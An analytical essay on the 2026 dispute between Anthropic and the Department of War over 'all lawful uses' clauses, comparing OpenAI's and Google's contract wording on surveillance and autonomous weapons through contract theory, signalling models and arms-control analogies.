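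Staff and consumers may also react badly when a supplier appears to give way. Tillipman writes that the boycott of OpenAI after its February deal helped push Claude to first place in Apple's App Store. If Anthropic had given way, it would probably have faced a worse reaction from its own employees, because it had built much of its reputation on safety.

Competition, however, gives a supplier a reason to concede. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." A supplier that refuses in order to protect its principles may therefore lose the contract without preventing the use it objects to.

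### The terms OpenAI obtained

The best evidence against a simple precedent account is that the department accepted limits from OpenAI on the same subjects. If any exception was dangerous because other companies would ask for the same one, the department should not have granted one to a company that would publicise it, hours after cutting off Anthropic.

Tillipman explains that the two companies wanted different kinds of limit. Anthropic reportedly sought explicit prohibitions that it could enforce, while OpenAI's agreement refers to existing law and department policy, which the government interprets. She says the department accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling the system during an operation and looked like "an agreement rather than a constraint". Michael has similarly said that nobody can put the military's rules "in the hands of one private company".

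One version of the precedent explanation still holds. If a clause only repeats what the law already requires, the next supplier gains almost nothing by copying it. The department could grant the clause to all eight suppliers without giving up much, and still maintain that no company may add limits of its own.

But by March 2, OpenAI said the department had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Existing law did not require this restriction. One way to reconcile it with the department's principle is to treat it as a limit on what the department had bought, which every contract has. In June, GSA similarly tied its licence to the scope of each contract. But such a limit can rule out some of the same uses as a prohibition. The department may therefore have objected less to losing a use than to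 a company claiming the right to forbid it.

OpenAI may also have had more leverage. The two sides negotiated the deal in a few days, while the department was losing the company that had been first on its classified networks. The department had more to gain by signing than it had a week earlier, and the condition for signing predicts that such a buyer will accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

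Hostility to Anthropic is another possible explanation. President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". In a leaked internal memo, Dario Amodei told staff that the department disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. Amodei was not a neutral observer, but a political grudge would explain why two companies with similar stated limits were treated so differently.

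Precedent explains the punishment better than it explains the department's demand. The department had asked for "all lawful uses" months before the public quarrel, and Michael was still trying to finish a contract after the designation. By autumn, at least part of the government was no longer avoiding the company. On October 27, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to offer agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

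## Wording and interpretation: who decides what the clause forbids

A promise not to do X also hinders acts that someone could call X. If a department agrees not to use an AI model for mass surveillance of Americans, it plainly may not use the model to track every car in Ohio. But suppose an analyst asks the model to study phones that were near a foreign air base last year, and 300 of them belong to American tourists. Two honest people could disagree about whether the clause forbids the search. In the condition for signing, $dD$ is the expected loss from such disagreements, which depends on how often they arise and who settles them.

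### The cost of tasks near the line

The buyer in the option-value example gains $20 million by signing a five-year contract. Suppose it gives the model 10,000 tasks a year, and 0.5% of them, or 50, come close enough to the limit to cause a dispute. If each dispute costs $100,000 in lawyers' time and delay, the total is $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. The buyer should therefore refuse, even if it never wants to do X and would win all 250 disputes.

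The department would sign if there were fewer than 40 disputes a year. It would also sign if it expected each year's answers to halve the number of disputes the next year, because the total cost would then be about $9.7 million. Officers can drop a borderline task instead of arguing about it. If a typical borderline task is worth $50,000, dropping all 250 costs $12.5 million. That is cheaper than disputing them, but it is still a loss, and nobody outside the department would see it.

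The average may also hide a few very expensive cases. A dispute that causes a $10 million delay to a military operation costs as much as 100 ordinary ones.

Anthropic's restrictions seem to have caused few disputes. The company could not see the department's prompts, so it could rarely object. The department might still have expected more trouble once Claude was on GenAI.mil, where more of its staff would presumably use it.

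### The right to decide unclear cases

No contract can settle every borderline case in advance, so someone needs a *residual control right*, the right to decide the cases the contract leaves open. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that owning an asset essentially means having this right over it. They used the idea to explain why some insurance agents own their client lists while others work from one the insurer owns. An agent who owns the list can take it elsewhere, and so has more reason to work at keeping the clients.

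Hart and John Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to larger groups. In one of their examples, a chef could learn to cook gourmet meals for a tycoon on a yacht. Suppose the training costs the chef 100 and the meals are worth 240 to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the tycoon and the skipper, and an even three-way split gives the chef 80, less than the training costs. If the tycoon owns the yacht and can replace the skipper, the chef and the tycoon split the 240 evenly, so the chef gets 120 and takes the training.

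When the Department of War builds systems around Claude, it is in a similar position to the chef. It has to spend money before it knows which uses Anthropic will object to, and it will spend less if it expects objections. But Anthropic invests too, and may put less effort into a military model if it expects the department to stretch the terms. Under the theory, the right should go to whichever party's investment matters more, which does not obviously favour either side here. The theory also leaves out harm to people outside the contract, which was Anthropic's main concern about surveillance.

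An "all lawful uses" clause gives the buyer the residual control right over every lawful use that the parties did not discuss. Anthropic had already conceded most of this when it agreed to keep only two restrictions. The two sides still disagreed about who would decide what counted as mass surveillance or autonomous warfare.

The right to decide gives little control to someone who does not know what is happening. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A manager who has no time to study a proposal will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate recommends. Anthropic's restrictions may have given it some formal authority over the use of Claude, but the department saw the prompts and ran the model, so it had most of the real authority.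 Secretary Hegseth's word "veto" therefore overstated the company's day-to-day control.

The government has since tried to keep real authority for itself. Under NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system (quoted in LexBlog, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations divides the dispute with Anthropic into two questions, who controls a deployed system and what the system may lawfully do, and considers this requirement an answer to the first.

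### Leaving a term vague on purpose

Parties sometimes leave a term vague even though they could make it precise. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, showed that this can benefit both parties when they cannot enforce another part of the deal. For example, parents cannot prove in court that a nanny was unkind. They could promise her a fixed bonus, but they may do better to leave the bonus open, so that they can pay more if she is kind.

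A supplier that cannot check how the buyer uses its product might likewise want its own duties to be loosely defined, so that it could be slow to deliver the next model if it became suspicious. The department feared this sort of discretion, so it had a reason to want the supplier's duties spelled out.

Vague wording can also hide a disagreement, as the judge Staughton said of business people who choose ambiguous words so that they can sign. This seems the more likely explanation for some of the vague wording in OpenAI's contract, which the two sides negotiated in a few days. Sam Altman announced that the department "agrees with these principles, reflects them in law and policy", according to The Intercept (2026). Both sides could accept that sentence while disagreeing about what law and policy required.

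### OpenAI's clause on weapons

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes parts of the contract. These begin with permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes", so any lawful use is allowed unless later wording excludes it.

Under the weapons clause, the department will not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because of that condition, a lawyer has to find another rule that requires human control in the case at hand. If there is none, the clause forbids nothing. The contract likewise rules out other high-stakes decisions only where the same authorities already require a person's approval.

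The most relevant policy is Directive 3000.09, the department's rules on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must let the people who command and operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A person need not approve each attack, because an officer can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, and "appropriate" can mean different things for different weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

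The directive mainly requires testing and approval. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. For the most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve development, and a slightly different group of three must approve the finished system before troops use it. Emil Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three who approve development. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

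A fully autonomous weapon that passed its tests and reviews could therefore comply with both the directive and OpenAI's clause. Anthropic's restriction would have prohibited using Claude in the same weapon. OpenAI says its contract would not permit such a use anyway, but it relies largely on its technical safeguards for this.

The department can also change the directive, although it must tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, NSPM-11 required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review the policy every year. A letter from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes one aim of the update, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A law would be harder for the department to revise, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate effort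 to write one.

### Whether the contract freezes the law

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department must keep to the current standards even if it later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published words do not achieve this. They make roughly four points:

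- Courts normally judge whether an act is lawful when a party performs it. In 1871, a railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to make the railway honour the old promise.
- The sentence that cites Directive 3000.09 only describes what the directive requires. It does not make the directive part of the contract.
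- Lawyers who want to fix the law at a certain date have a tool for it, a *freezing clause*, which is found mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI has published no such clause.
- The government cannot sign away its power to make new laws. The savings institutions in *Winstar* had promised to comply with "all applicable" statutes, and the Supreme Court took this to include later ones.

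The *Mottley* case is less relevant than Howard and Versweyveld suggest. Congress had made it illegal to keep the promise in that case, whereas OpenAI's critics mostly fear that the government will make more things legal. A buyer can keep a promise to be stricter than the law without breaking any law. For the same reason, a freezing clause would not restrict Congress. It could still legalise a new kind of weapon, and the department could build that weapon with another company's model.

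Their points about the text are much stronger. OpenAI's best reply is that the contract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, which would be odd if any later version would do. American courts generally prefer a reading that gives every term some effect. But the date appears only in the sentence about testing. The clause on weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date, and Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI whom Howard and Versweyveld quote, points out that the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". So the date might preserve the 2023 testing rules, but probably nothing else. Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended would not help much in court unless the department had shared that intention or known of it.

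Even a perfect freezing clause would preserve a directive that allows autonomous weapons, so the argument over freezing matters less for weapons than both sides imply. It matters more for surveillance, where there are real limits that a future government could repeal.

Unpublished parts of the contract might settle the question, but even the government has had trouble identifying the right document. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version, released in a lawsuit, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the final agreement does not contain it. The government blacked out the entire corresponding section in the released copy of the February 27 agreement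 for classified networks.

### When "lawful" restrains little

A limit that refers to the law is only as strict as the law. In re Arkansas' *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, argues that few statutes restrict which weapons the US military may use. Congress has banned chemical and biological weapons, for instance, but the author knows of no comparable statute limiting AI. Courts have also decided few national security cases, partly because people can sue only if they show they were harmed, which is difficult when the programme is secret.

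The author concludes that a buyer does not breach a "lawful purposes" clause by doing something that is only arguably illegal. That may go a little too far, since a judge hearing a contract claim could decide whether the act was illegal. But until a judge did, the government would act on its own lawyers' opinion.

Purchased data is the clearest example. Phone apps and websites collect records of where people go and what they read, and brokers sell them. Current US law lets the government buy such data (Fortune, 2026). In 2018, the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant for a form of electronic location tracking. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, writes that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking the purchases are constitutional after that ruling, and that no independent court had reviewed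 them as of March 2026. An agency can therefore call a purchase lawful when only its own lawyers have examined the question.

AI makes these purchases more useful. An agency could always buy more records than its staff could read, so the cost of analysis limited what it learned from them. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* gives the example of an AI that reads every message in a database and assigns each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Cheap analysis could let an agency use these records to watch millions of people without any change in the law. This was Dario Amodei's main objection to relying on existing law.

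OpenAI's original contract did little about this. It required the department to handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment and several named laws and orders, which already applied. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with these authorities". Axios' *Scoop* notes that location, browsing and financial records from data brokers might not have counted as "private information".

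### The addition of March 2

Three days after the deal, OpenAI and the department added a clause that begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and then rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman observes that the opening words could either reinforce the prohibition or make it conditional. If they make it conditional, the department may still carry out any domestic surveillance that the law allows, and the clause achieves almost nothing. Tillipman thinks the rest of the agreement supports this weaker reading, because it leaves the government to interpret the law throughout.

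The next sentence gives OpenAI a good argument for the stronger reading. It records the department's understanding that the limit covers deliberate tracking, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Since the law seems to allow the government to buy this information, the sentence would have no effect if the limit covered only illegal surveillance. A court that wanted to give every term some effect would therefore have reason to conclude that the department had agreed not to do something lawful. This is probably the most valuable sentence in the published text, and because of it, the claim that OpenAI accepted only existing law is too simple.

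Several words narrow the clause, most importantly "intentionally" and "deliberate". The government usually describes its collection of Americans' data in foreign intelligence work as incidental, meaning that it expects to collect some but is not aiming to. Laperruque mentions that US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. Tillipman suggests that defining surveillance to include such foreseeable results would reduce the problem.

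Laperruque also points out that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already has. The words "tracking", "monitoring" and "use" may cover such searches, but OpenAI has not published definitions of them.

The protected group is also narrow. "U.S. persons and nationals" covers citizens, permanent residents and a few smaller categories. By definition, it excludes undocumented immigrants and foreigners who are in the country legally but temporarily. The former CIA lawyer points out this omission and suspects that the drafters chose the phrase for that reason.

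Laperruque considers OpenAI's separate exclusion of the department's intelligence agencies meaningful because those agencies buy a lot of data. But it is unclear whether an analyst at one of them could ask a colleague in another part of the department to run a search. Most of these questions would apply to the analyst with the 300 tourists' phones, and a department lawyer could probably approve the search under the published wording.

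### Google's agreement

Google amended its own contract with the department in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The news site The Information reported some of the text, which Reuters could not verify. According to the Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, the reported text allows the department to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". In it, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for," mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

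This wording comes close to writing a statement of intention into a contract. "Is not intended for" describes a purpose, and lawyers usually read "should" as advice where "shall" would impose a duty. The agreement also denies Google any right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for these purposes without appropriate human oversight.

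It is also unclear whether the words about oversight apply only to weapons or also to surveillance. If they apply to both, the text does not even discourage mass surveillance that has appropriate oversight.

Google's text covers more than OpenAI's in one respect, because it names target selection and applies whether or not any existing policy requires human control. An autonomous weapon that satisfied Directive 3000.09 might fall outside OpenAI's clause but go against Google's, if the department's idea of appropriate judgment fell short of "appropriate human oversight and control". But Google could do little except complain, since a "should" gives a supplier very little to enforce. If the reported text is accurate, the department was willing to sign a broad description of unwanted uses as long as it imposed no clear duty. That fits a buyer that mainly fears disputes and outside control, but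 it fits equally well with a buyer that wanted to keep those uses available.

### The case for government interpretation

The department's best argument is about who should decide unclear cases, not how likely it is to do X. Its officials think the elected government should decide them. Voters can replace a president and Congress can refuse to fund a programme, but the public cannot remove the chief executive of Anthropic. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 accordingly refers to "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". If a strike goes wrong, an officer and a secretary should have to answer for it, and their responsibility is clearer if no company shared in the decision.

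The argument is also practical. With eight suppliers, eight legal departments might each define "surveillance" differently, and whether an analyst could run a search would depend on which model they were using. Companies also have their own interests, such as sales abroad. People who trust Anthropic's judgment might feel differently about a supplier that refused to let the military use its model to defend a particular ally.

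Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it was worrying for companies to make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations". She objected to corporate influence in general, including influence over which targets a system recommends, so she was not endorsing the department's position.

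One reply is that a supplier does not govern anyone by refusing to sell a product for some use. The department can buy another model or build its own, and Congress can change the law. A supplier's limit is more like a veto when there is no good substitute. That was closer to true for classified work in February 2026 than it is now, because the department now has several suppliers.

The department is only one part of the elected government. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, its lawyers are usually the first to interpret the law, and in secret programmes their interpretation may be final. Laperruque recalls that in 2001, government lawyers wrote memos approving dragnet surveillance of Americans. The government later withdrew the memos as unsound, but for years officials treated them as the law. Relying on the government's own interpretation is a particular problem for purchased data, where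 the courts had not tested its reasoning.

A democratic government can also choose to make promises, as it does whenever it signs a contract. Few people would say that a builder who enforces a contract against the government has overruled the voters.

The democratic argument better explains why the department would not let Anthropic interpret a restriction than why it would not accept one. The department could have signed a ban on named uses and kept the right to decide, at least at first, what the ban covered. The March 2 wording comes fairly close to that arrangement. An unnamed Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

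The official may be right, since the department accepted OpenAI's wording on commercial data within days of breaking with Anthropic. But in the same period, Michael complained on the podcast that Anthropic refused to allow the bulk collection of public information. If he thought OpenAI's wording allowed this, because such collection would not be "deliberate" tracking of Americans, then the department had kept the ability to collect this information as well as the right to interpret the clause.

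## What a refusal tells the other side

An honest buyer might refuse a clause to keep its options open, to avoid setting a precedent, or to avoid disputes over wording. But a buyer with a hidden plan can cite the same reasons, so the supplier still has to decide how worried to be.

### If honesty were free to prove

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) used a seller of apples to illustrate an argument for assuming the worst. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside. He can be vague but is not allowed to lie. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true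 number.

Economists call this *unravelling*. Sellers with full boxes speak up, which makes silence look worse, so sellers with slightly emptier boxes speak up too, until only those with empty boxes stay silent. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can report or withhold facts about his product, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

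Grossman also considered qualities that are hard to check, such as how well a car is built. Buyers can still see whether the car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty. If he offers less than a full warranty, buyers should conclude that he is trying to mislead them. A use restriction is a little like a warranty, because a supplier cannot inspect a buyer's plans but may be able to find out what the buyer later does.

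However, Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, and that an honest seller loses nothing by offering full cover. Whether a buyer will want to do X depends partly on events outside its control, such as a war, and an honest buyer may lose a lot by making the promise.

### When proof is expensive

Suppose four buyers have chances of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of doing X. The supplier adds $1 million to its price for every 10 percentage points of risk. It cannot tell the buyers apart, so it charges each one an extra $1.5 million for the average risk of 15%.

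If proof is free, the 0% buyer proves its risk and pays nothing extra. The three silent buyers now have an average risk of 20%, so the supplier charges them $2 million each. The 10% buyer then proves its risk to save $1 million, and the 20% buyer proves its risk next. Only the 30% buyer stays silent, so the supplier can infer its risk.

If proof costs each buyer $1.2 million, the 0% buyer still provides it, because $1.2 million is less than $1.5 million. But the 10% buyer would pay $2.2 million in all, more than the $2 million it pays if it stays silent, so the unravelling stops there. If proof costs $1.6 million, even the 0% buyer stays silent, and the supplier learns nothing from anyone's silence.

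A party may also stay silent because several audiences are listening. Bond and Zeng argue in *Silence is Safest* (2018) that disclosure is risky for someone who does not know what the audience would like to hear. A defence department's promise not to build autonomous weapons, for example, would reassure a supplier with Anthropic's concerns, but it might also reassure an enemy the department wants to deter.

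Silence can even be a sign of quality. Bond and Zeng cite a study in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them, while restaurants with slightly lower ratings displayed theirs to stand out from worse ones. Staying silent works only for a restaurant that customers already have other reasons to trust.

In practice, people may not be suspicious enough when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory game in which some players could disclose or withhold private information. These players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many of the players on the other side were too trusting when told nothing, unless they got repeated feedback.

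### How far to revise a suspicion

*Bayes' rule* is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose 1,000 buyers all say they do not intend to do X, but 100 of them (10%) do intend it, and all 100 refuse to sign a clause against it. Of the 900 honest buyers, 540 (60%) also refuse because the promise would be too burdensome.

Of the 640 buyers that refuse, 100 intend to do X, so the chance that a refusing buyer intends to do X is about 16%. The refusal strengthens the supplier's suspicion, but the buyer is still probably honest.

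If only 10% of the honest buyers refuse, there are 90 of them alongside the same 100 who intend to do X. The chance is then 100 in 190, or about 53%. In general, let $p$ be the chance before the refusal, $s$ the share of buyers with a hidden plan that refuse, and $h$ the share of honest buyers that refuse. Then

$$\text{chance of a hidden plan after a refusal} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)h}$$

In unravelling, $s$ is 1 and $h$ is 0, so a refusal proves that the buyer intends to do what it says it won't. If every honest buyer refuses too, the chance that a buyer who refuses has that intention stays at 10%.

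Two people who start from the same 10% can therefore disagree sharply about what the same refusal means, just because they disagree about how often an honest buyer in that position would refuse.

Buyers with a hidden plan would probably not all refuse, either. If nobody can check whether they keep the promise, they may prefer to sign. If half of them sign, the supplier faces 50 refusals from buyers with a hidden plan and 540 from honest ones, and the chance that a refusing buyer has a hidden plan falls to about 8%, below the original 10%. A refusal is suspicious only if buyers with a hidden plan refuse more often than honest ones.

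Even an honest buyer might change its mind. Suppose, as in the option-value example, that each honest refuser has a 4.9% chance of later wanting X, and that every buyer that wants X does it. In the 16% case, the total chance that the buyer does X is then nearly 20%. A supplier that mainly wants to prevent X should use this total, since the 16% is only the chance that the buyer is lying.

### Evidence that separates honest buyers from the rest

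The supplier can learn more by offering a less restrictive promise, such as a clause that expires after a year or that the buyer can leave with 30 days' notice. The buyer would give up less freedom to change its plans, so most honest buyers should accept. Suppose that 432 of the 540 honest refusers accept, but only 10 of the 100 with a hidden plan do. Then 90 of the 198 buyers that refuse again have a hidden plan (45%), compared with 10 of the 442 that accept (about 2%). The second refusal is much stronger evidence of a hidden plan than the first.

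If the buyer can withdraw from the promise without telling anyone, a buyer with a hidden plan can accept it as easily as an honest one. Requiring notice distinguishes them better, because it delays an honest buyer only a little, while a buyer that wanted to do X in secret loses its secrecy.

A buyer's alternative to the clause can also help the other side judge its intentions, provided a buyer with a hidden plan would give up more by offering it than an honest buyer would. Letting an outside inspector read the usage logs meets this condition, but repeating the existing law does not, since both types of buyer would give up about the same.

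Sometimes a buyer refuses a limit from one supplier and accepts what looks like the same limit from another. If the two limits are the same, the buyer probably did not much want to do what they forbid, and objected to the first supplier or to that supplier's power to enforce the limit. If the second limit is looser, a buyer with a hidden plan may have accepted it for that reason.

A refusal also reveals less when the buyer has refused many other clauses. A tenant who strikes only the no-pets clause from her lease draws attention to pets, but if she strikes every restriction, her landlord learns less about whether she plans to keep a dog.

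### What the request reveals

Asking for a clause also sends a signal. If a landlord insists that a tenant promise never to complain about damp, the tenant will wonder whether the home is damp.

Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling*, showed that private information can make people leave useful terms out of a contract. In her model, the party that designs the contract knows something about itself that the other side does not, and writing or enforcing a term costs money. She proved that the contract then has more gaps than those costs alone would explain.

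Suppose a singer who is rarely ill would like a clause that pays her if illness forces her to cancel a tour. Full cover would be worth $3,000 to her and would cost $1,000 to draft, so she would ask for it if the promoter knew how healthy she was. But he does not know, and singers who are often ill want the clause most, so if she asks for it he may assume she is one of them and cut her fee. She could ask for cover so limited that a singer who is often ill would not settle for it, but this would be worth only $800 to her, less than the cost of drafting it. So she signs a contract with no illness clause, which is a sign that she is healthy.

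A gap in a warranty is a bad sign in Grossman's theory because a full warranty costs a good seller little, whereas a gap in the singer's contract is a good sign because the missing clause is worth most to a singer who is often ill. A buyer's refusal of a use restriction is closer to the warranty case, since a buyer that never does X gives up the least by promising not to do it. But the supplier's request for the restriction can also be a bad sign, as Spier described. When Anthropic asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, it told the Department of War that it did not think Claude was ready for them. Its request for a ban on surveillance suggested that it did not trust the law, the department or both.

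A buyer that feels distrusted may also behave worse. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld tested this with students in Zurich, pairing each "agent" with a "principal". The agent started with 120 points and could give any number of them to the principal, who received double. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the agent free or require a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

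Agents gave an average of about 25 points when the principal left them free and about 12 when the principal required at least 5. When the minimum was 10, the average was about 23 if the principal left them free and about 18 if the principal imposed it. Only the minimum of 20 raised the average, from about 17 to about 25. In theory, the principal should always set the minimum, because a selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum otherwise. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their choice.

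Later results are weaker. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) four times repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 students. They also found that some agents gave less when controlled, but the effect was usually too small to outweigh the benefit of the minimum. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) call the evidence from different countries mixed and suggest that a country's institutions may affect how people react. Some agents seem to mind a limit less when a neutral third party sets it, so a restriction from Congress might cause less resentment than the same one from a supplier.

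These games differ greatly from a defence contract. The agents were individuals dividing small sums, and they could not reject the minimum and find another principal. The Department of War also worked under Anthropic's restrictions for months without any apparent resentment. If the request did offend the department, the public argument around it was probably the reason. The department itself showed distrust by demanding "all lawful uses", since it was telling Anthropic that it would not rely on the company's judgment.

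### Zoom's terms of service

The video-call company Zoom faced a similar suspicion in 2023 and changed its text within days. It had revised its online terms in March, and the changes took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Zoom's Updated Terms of Service Signal Change in AI Data Usage Practices* (2023). Section 10.2 allowed the company to use "service generated data", meaning data about how people use Zoom, for "training and tuning of algorithms and models". CIO Dive reported that section 10.4 let Zoom do the same with customers' content, such as files and transcripts.

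In early August, users noticed and objected. On August 7, Zoom said section 10.2 was meant to establish that it owned the service data. It also added a sentence to section 10.4 stating that it would not use audio, video or chat content to train its AI models "without your consent".

The words "without your consent" left a large gap in Zoom's new sentence. Mozilla (2023), the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked whether Zoom would request consent explicitly or bundle it into the box people click to accept the terms at sign-up. If consent was bundled, nearly every customer would already have given it, and the new sentence would have protected almost nobody.

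Zoom rewrote the terms again a few days later. ISACA's *Lessons Learned From a Controversial Terms of Service Update* sets out the successive wordings. By August 11, Zoom stated in the terms that it "does not use" customers' audio, video, chat, screen sharing, attachments or similar communications to train its own or other companies' AI models. It had removed the consent exception and lengthened the list of protected content.

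But the verb had also changed, from "will not use" to "does not use". The first is a promise about the future, whereas the second could merely describe current practice, like the Malaysia Mining Corporation's "it is our policy". A court might well treat "does not use" as a promise because it is in a contract. Zoom could also revise its online terms, as it had just done three times in six months. And the new sentence covered communications, not service-generated data.

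Zoom could therefore make this concession without giving up much. Its online customers all had the same terms, so none had a separate deal in which to demand the same concession. Zoom (2023) explained that large businesses and customers in education and healthcare had their own contracts, which the changes did not affect. If Zoom later wanted to train on calls, it could try to change the terms. If it had refused, it might have lost many customers, who could easily switch to another video service.

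The change does not show what Zoom intended in March. An honest company with careless lawyers would have backed down quickly, but so would one that had planned to train on calls and decided the backlash was too damaging. The August 7 wording suggests that Zoom wanted to keep the option of training on content with consent, which is different from planning to do so secretly.

### Applying the test to the Pentagon

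Nobody can reliably estimate $h$ for the Department of War, because there is no large group of defence departments in the same position. But several facts are relevant to how often an honest department would have refused.

The department wanted the same "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, which counts in its favour. Under such a rule, officials would refuse even a restriction on something they would never want to do, so their refusal of these two restrictions reveals less about their intentions. But Hegseth may have chosen a general rule partly because he had particular uses in mind.

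CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* describes two alternatives to a clause: a written acknowledgement of existing rules and a place on an ethics board. They reveal little about the Pentagon's intentions, because a department with a hidden plan could have offered both without giving up much.

Emil Michael objected to listed exceptions because nobody can predict every use, and an honest buyer could share that objection. A clause that expired after a short trial, or that the department could cancel by giving notice, would have answered it. His response to such a clause would have been much more informative than his response to the exceptions, but public accounts of the talks do not seem to mention one.

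There is less need to infer anything from the refusal on autonomous weapons, because Michael openly described defensive systems he wanted. Doubt remains about other kinds of weapon. The limit the department accepted from OpenAI does little to resolve that doubt, since the limit applies only where another rule already requires human control.

The evidence on whether the department plans mass surveillance is mixed. If OpenAI's clause restricts the use of purchased data, the department gave up something that a buyer with such a plan would have wanted to keep, and suspicion should fall. If the clause only repeats existing law, a buyer with such a plan could have signed it too. Michael's complaint about the bulk collection of public information should raise suspicion somewhat.

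The refusal is probably weaker evidence of a surveillance plan than of a wish to build autonomous weapons. A department that planned to use Claude for secret surveillance might have found it easier to sign the clause and break it than to refuse in public and attract the attention of journalists, courts and Congress. Autonomous weapons are harder to hide, because building them takes testing, senior approval and many people.

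## Arms control: promises that are hard to check

When states negotiate over weapons, they have much the same problem as Anthropic. A rival says it has no plans to build something, and the other side wants a promise it can check. Such agreements are rare. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, most of it not limited by any agreement.

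Coe and Vaynman think each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret doesn't fully explain why states avoid arms control agreements, because a state that keeps its word can prove it by letting inspectors in. But inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as how well a base is defended, and their government may be able to use what they learn. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may therefore be too dangerous to allow.

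### The two conditions for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm, and the other might respond by attacking it or by arming too. They assume that the first state would arm if there were no deal, since otherwise the two would have nothing to negotiate. A deal then has to meet two conditions:

- The *transparency requirement* is that the inspecting state must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating does not pay.
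- The *security requirement* is that the inspectors must not learn so much that their government would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal.

If both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, the transparency requirement is roughly

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \geq \lambda W - k$$

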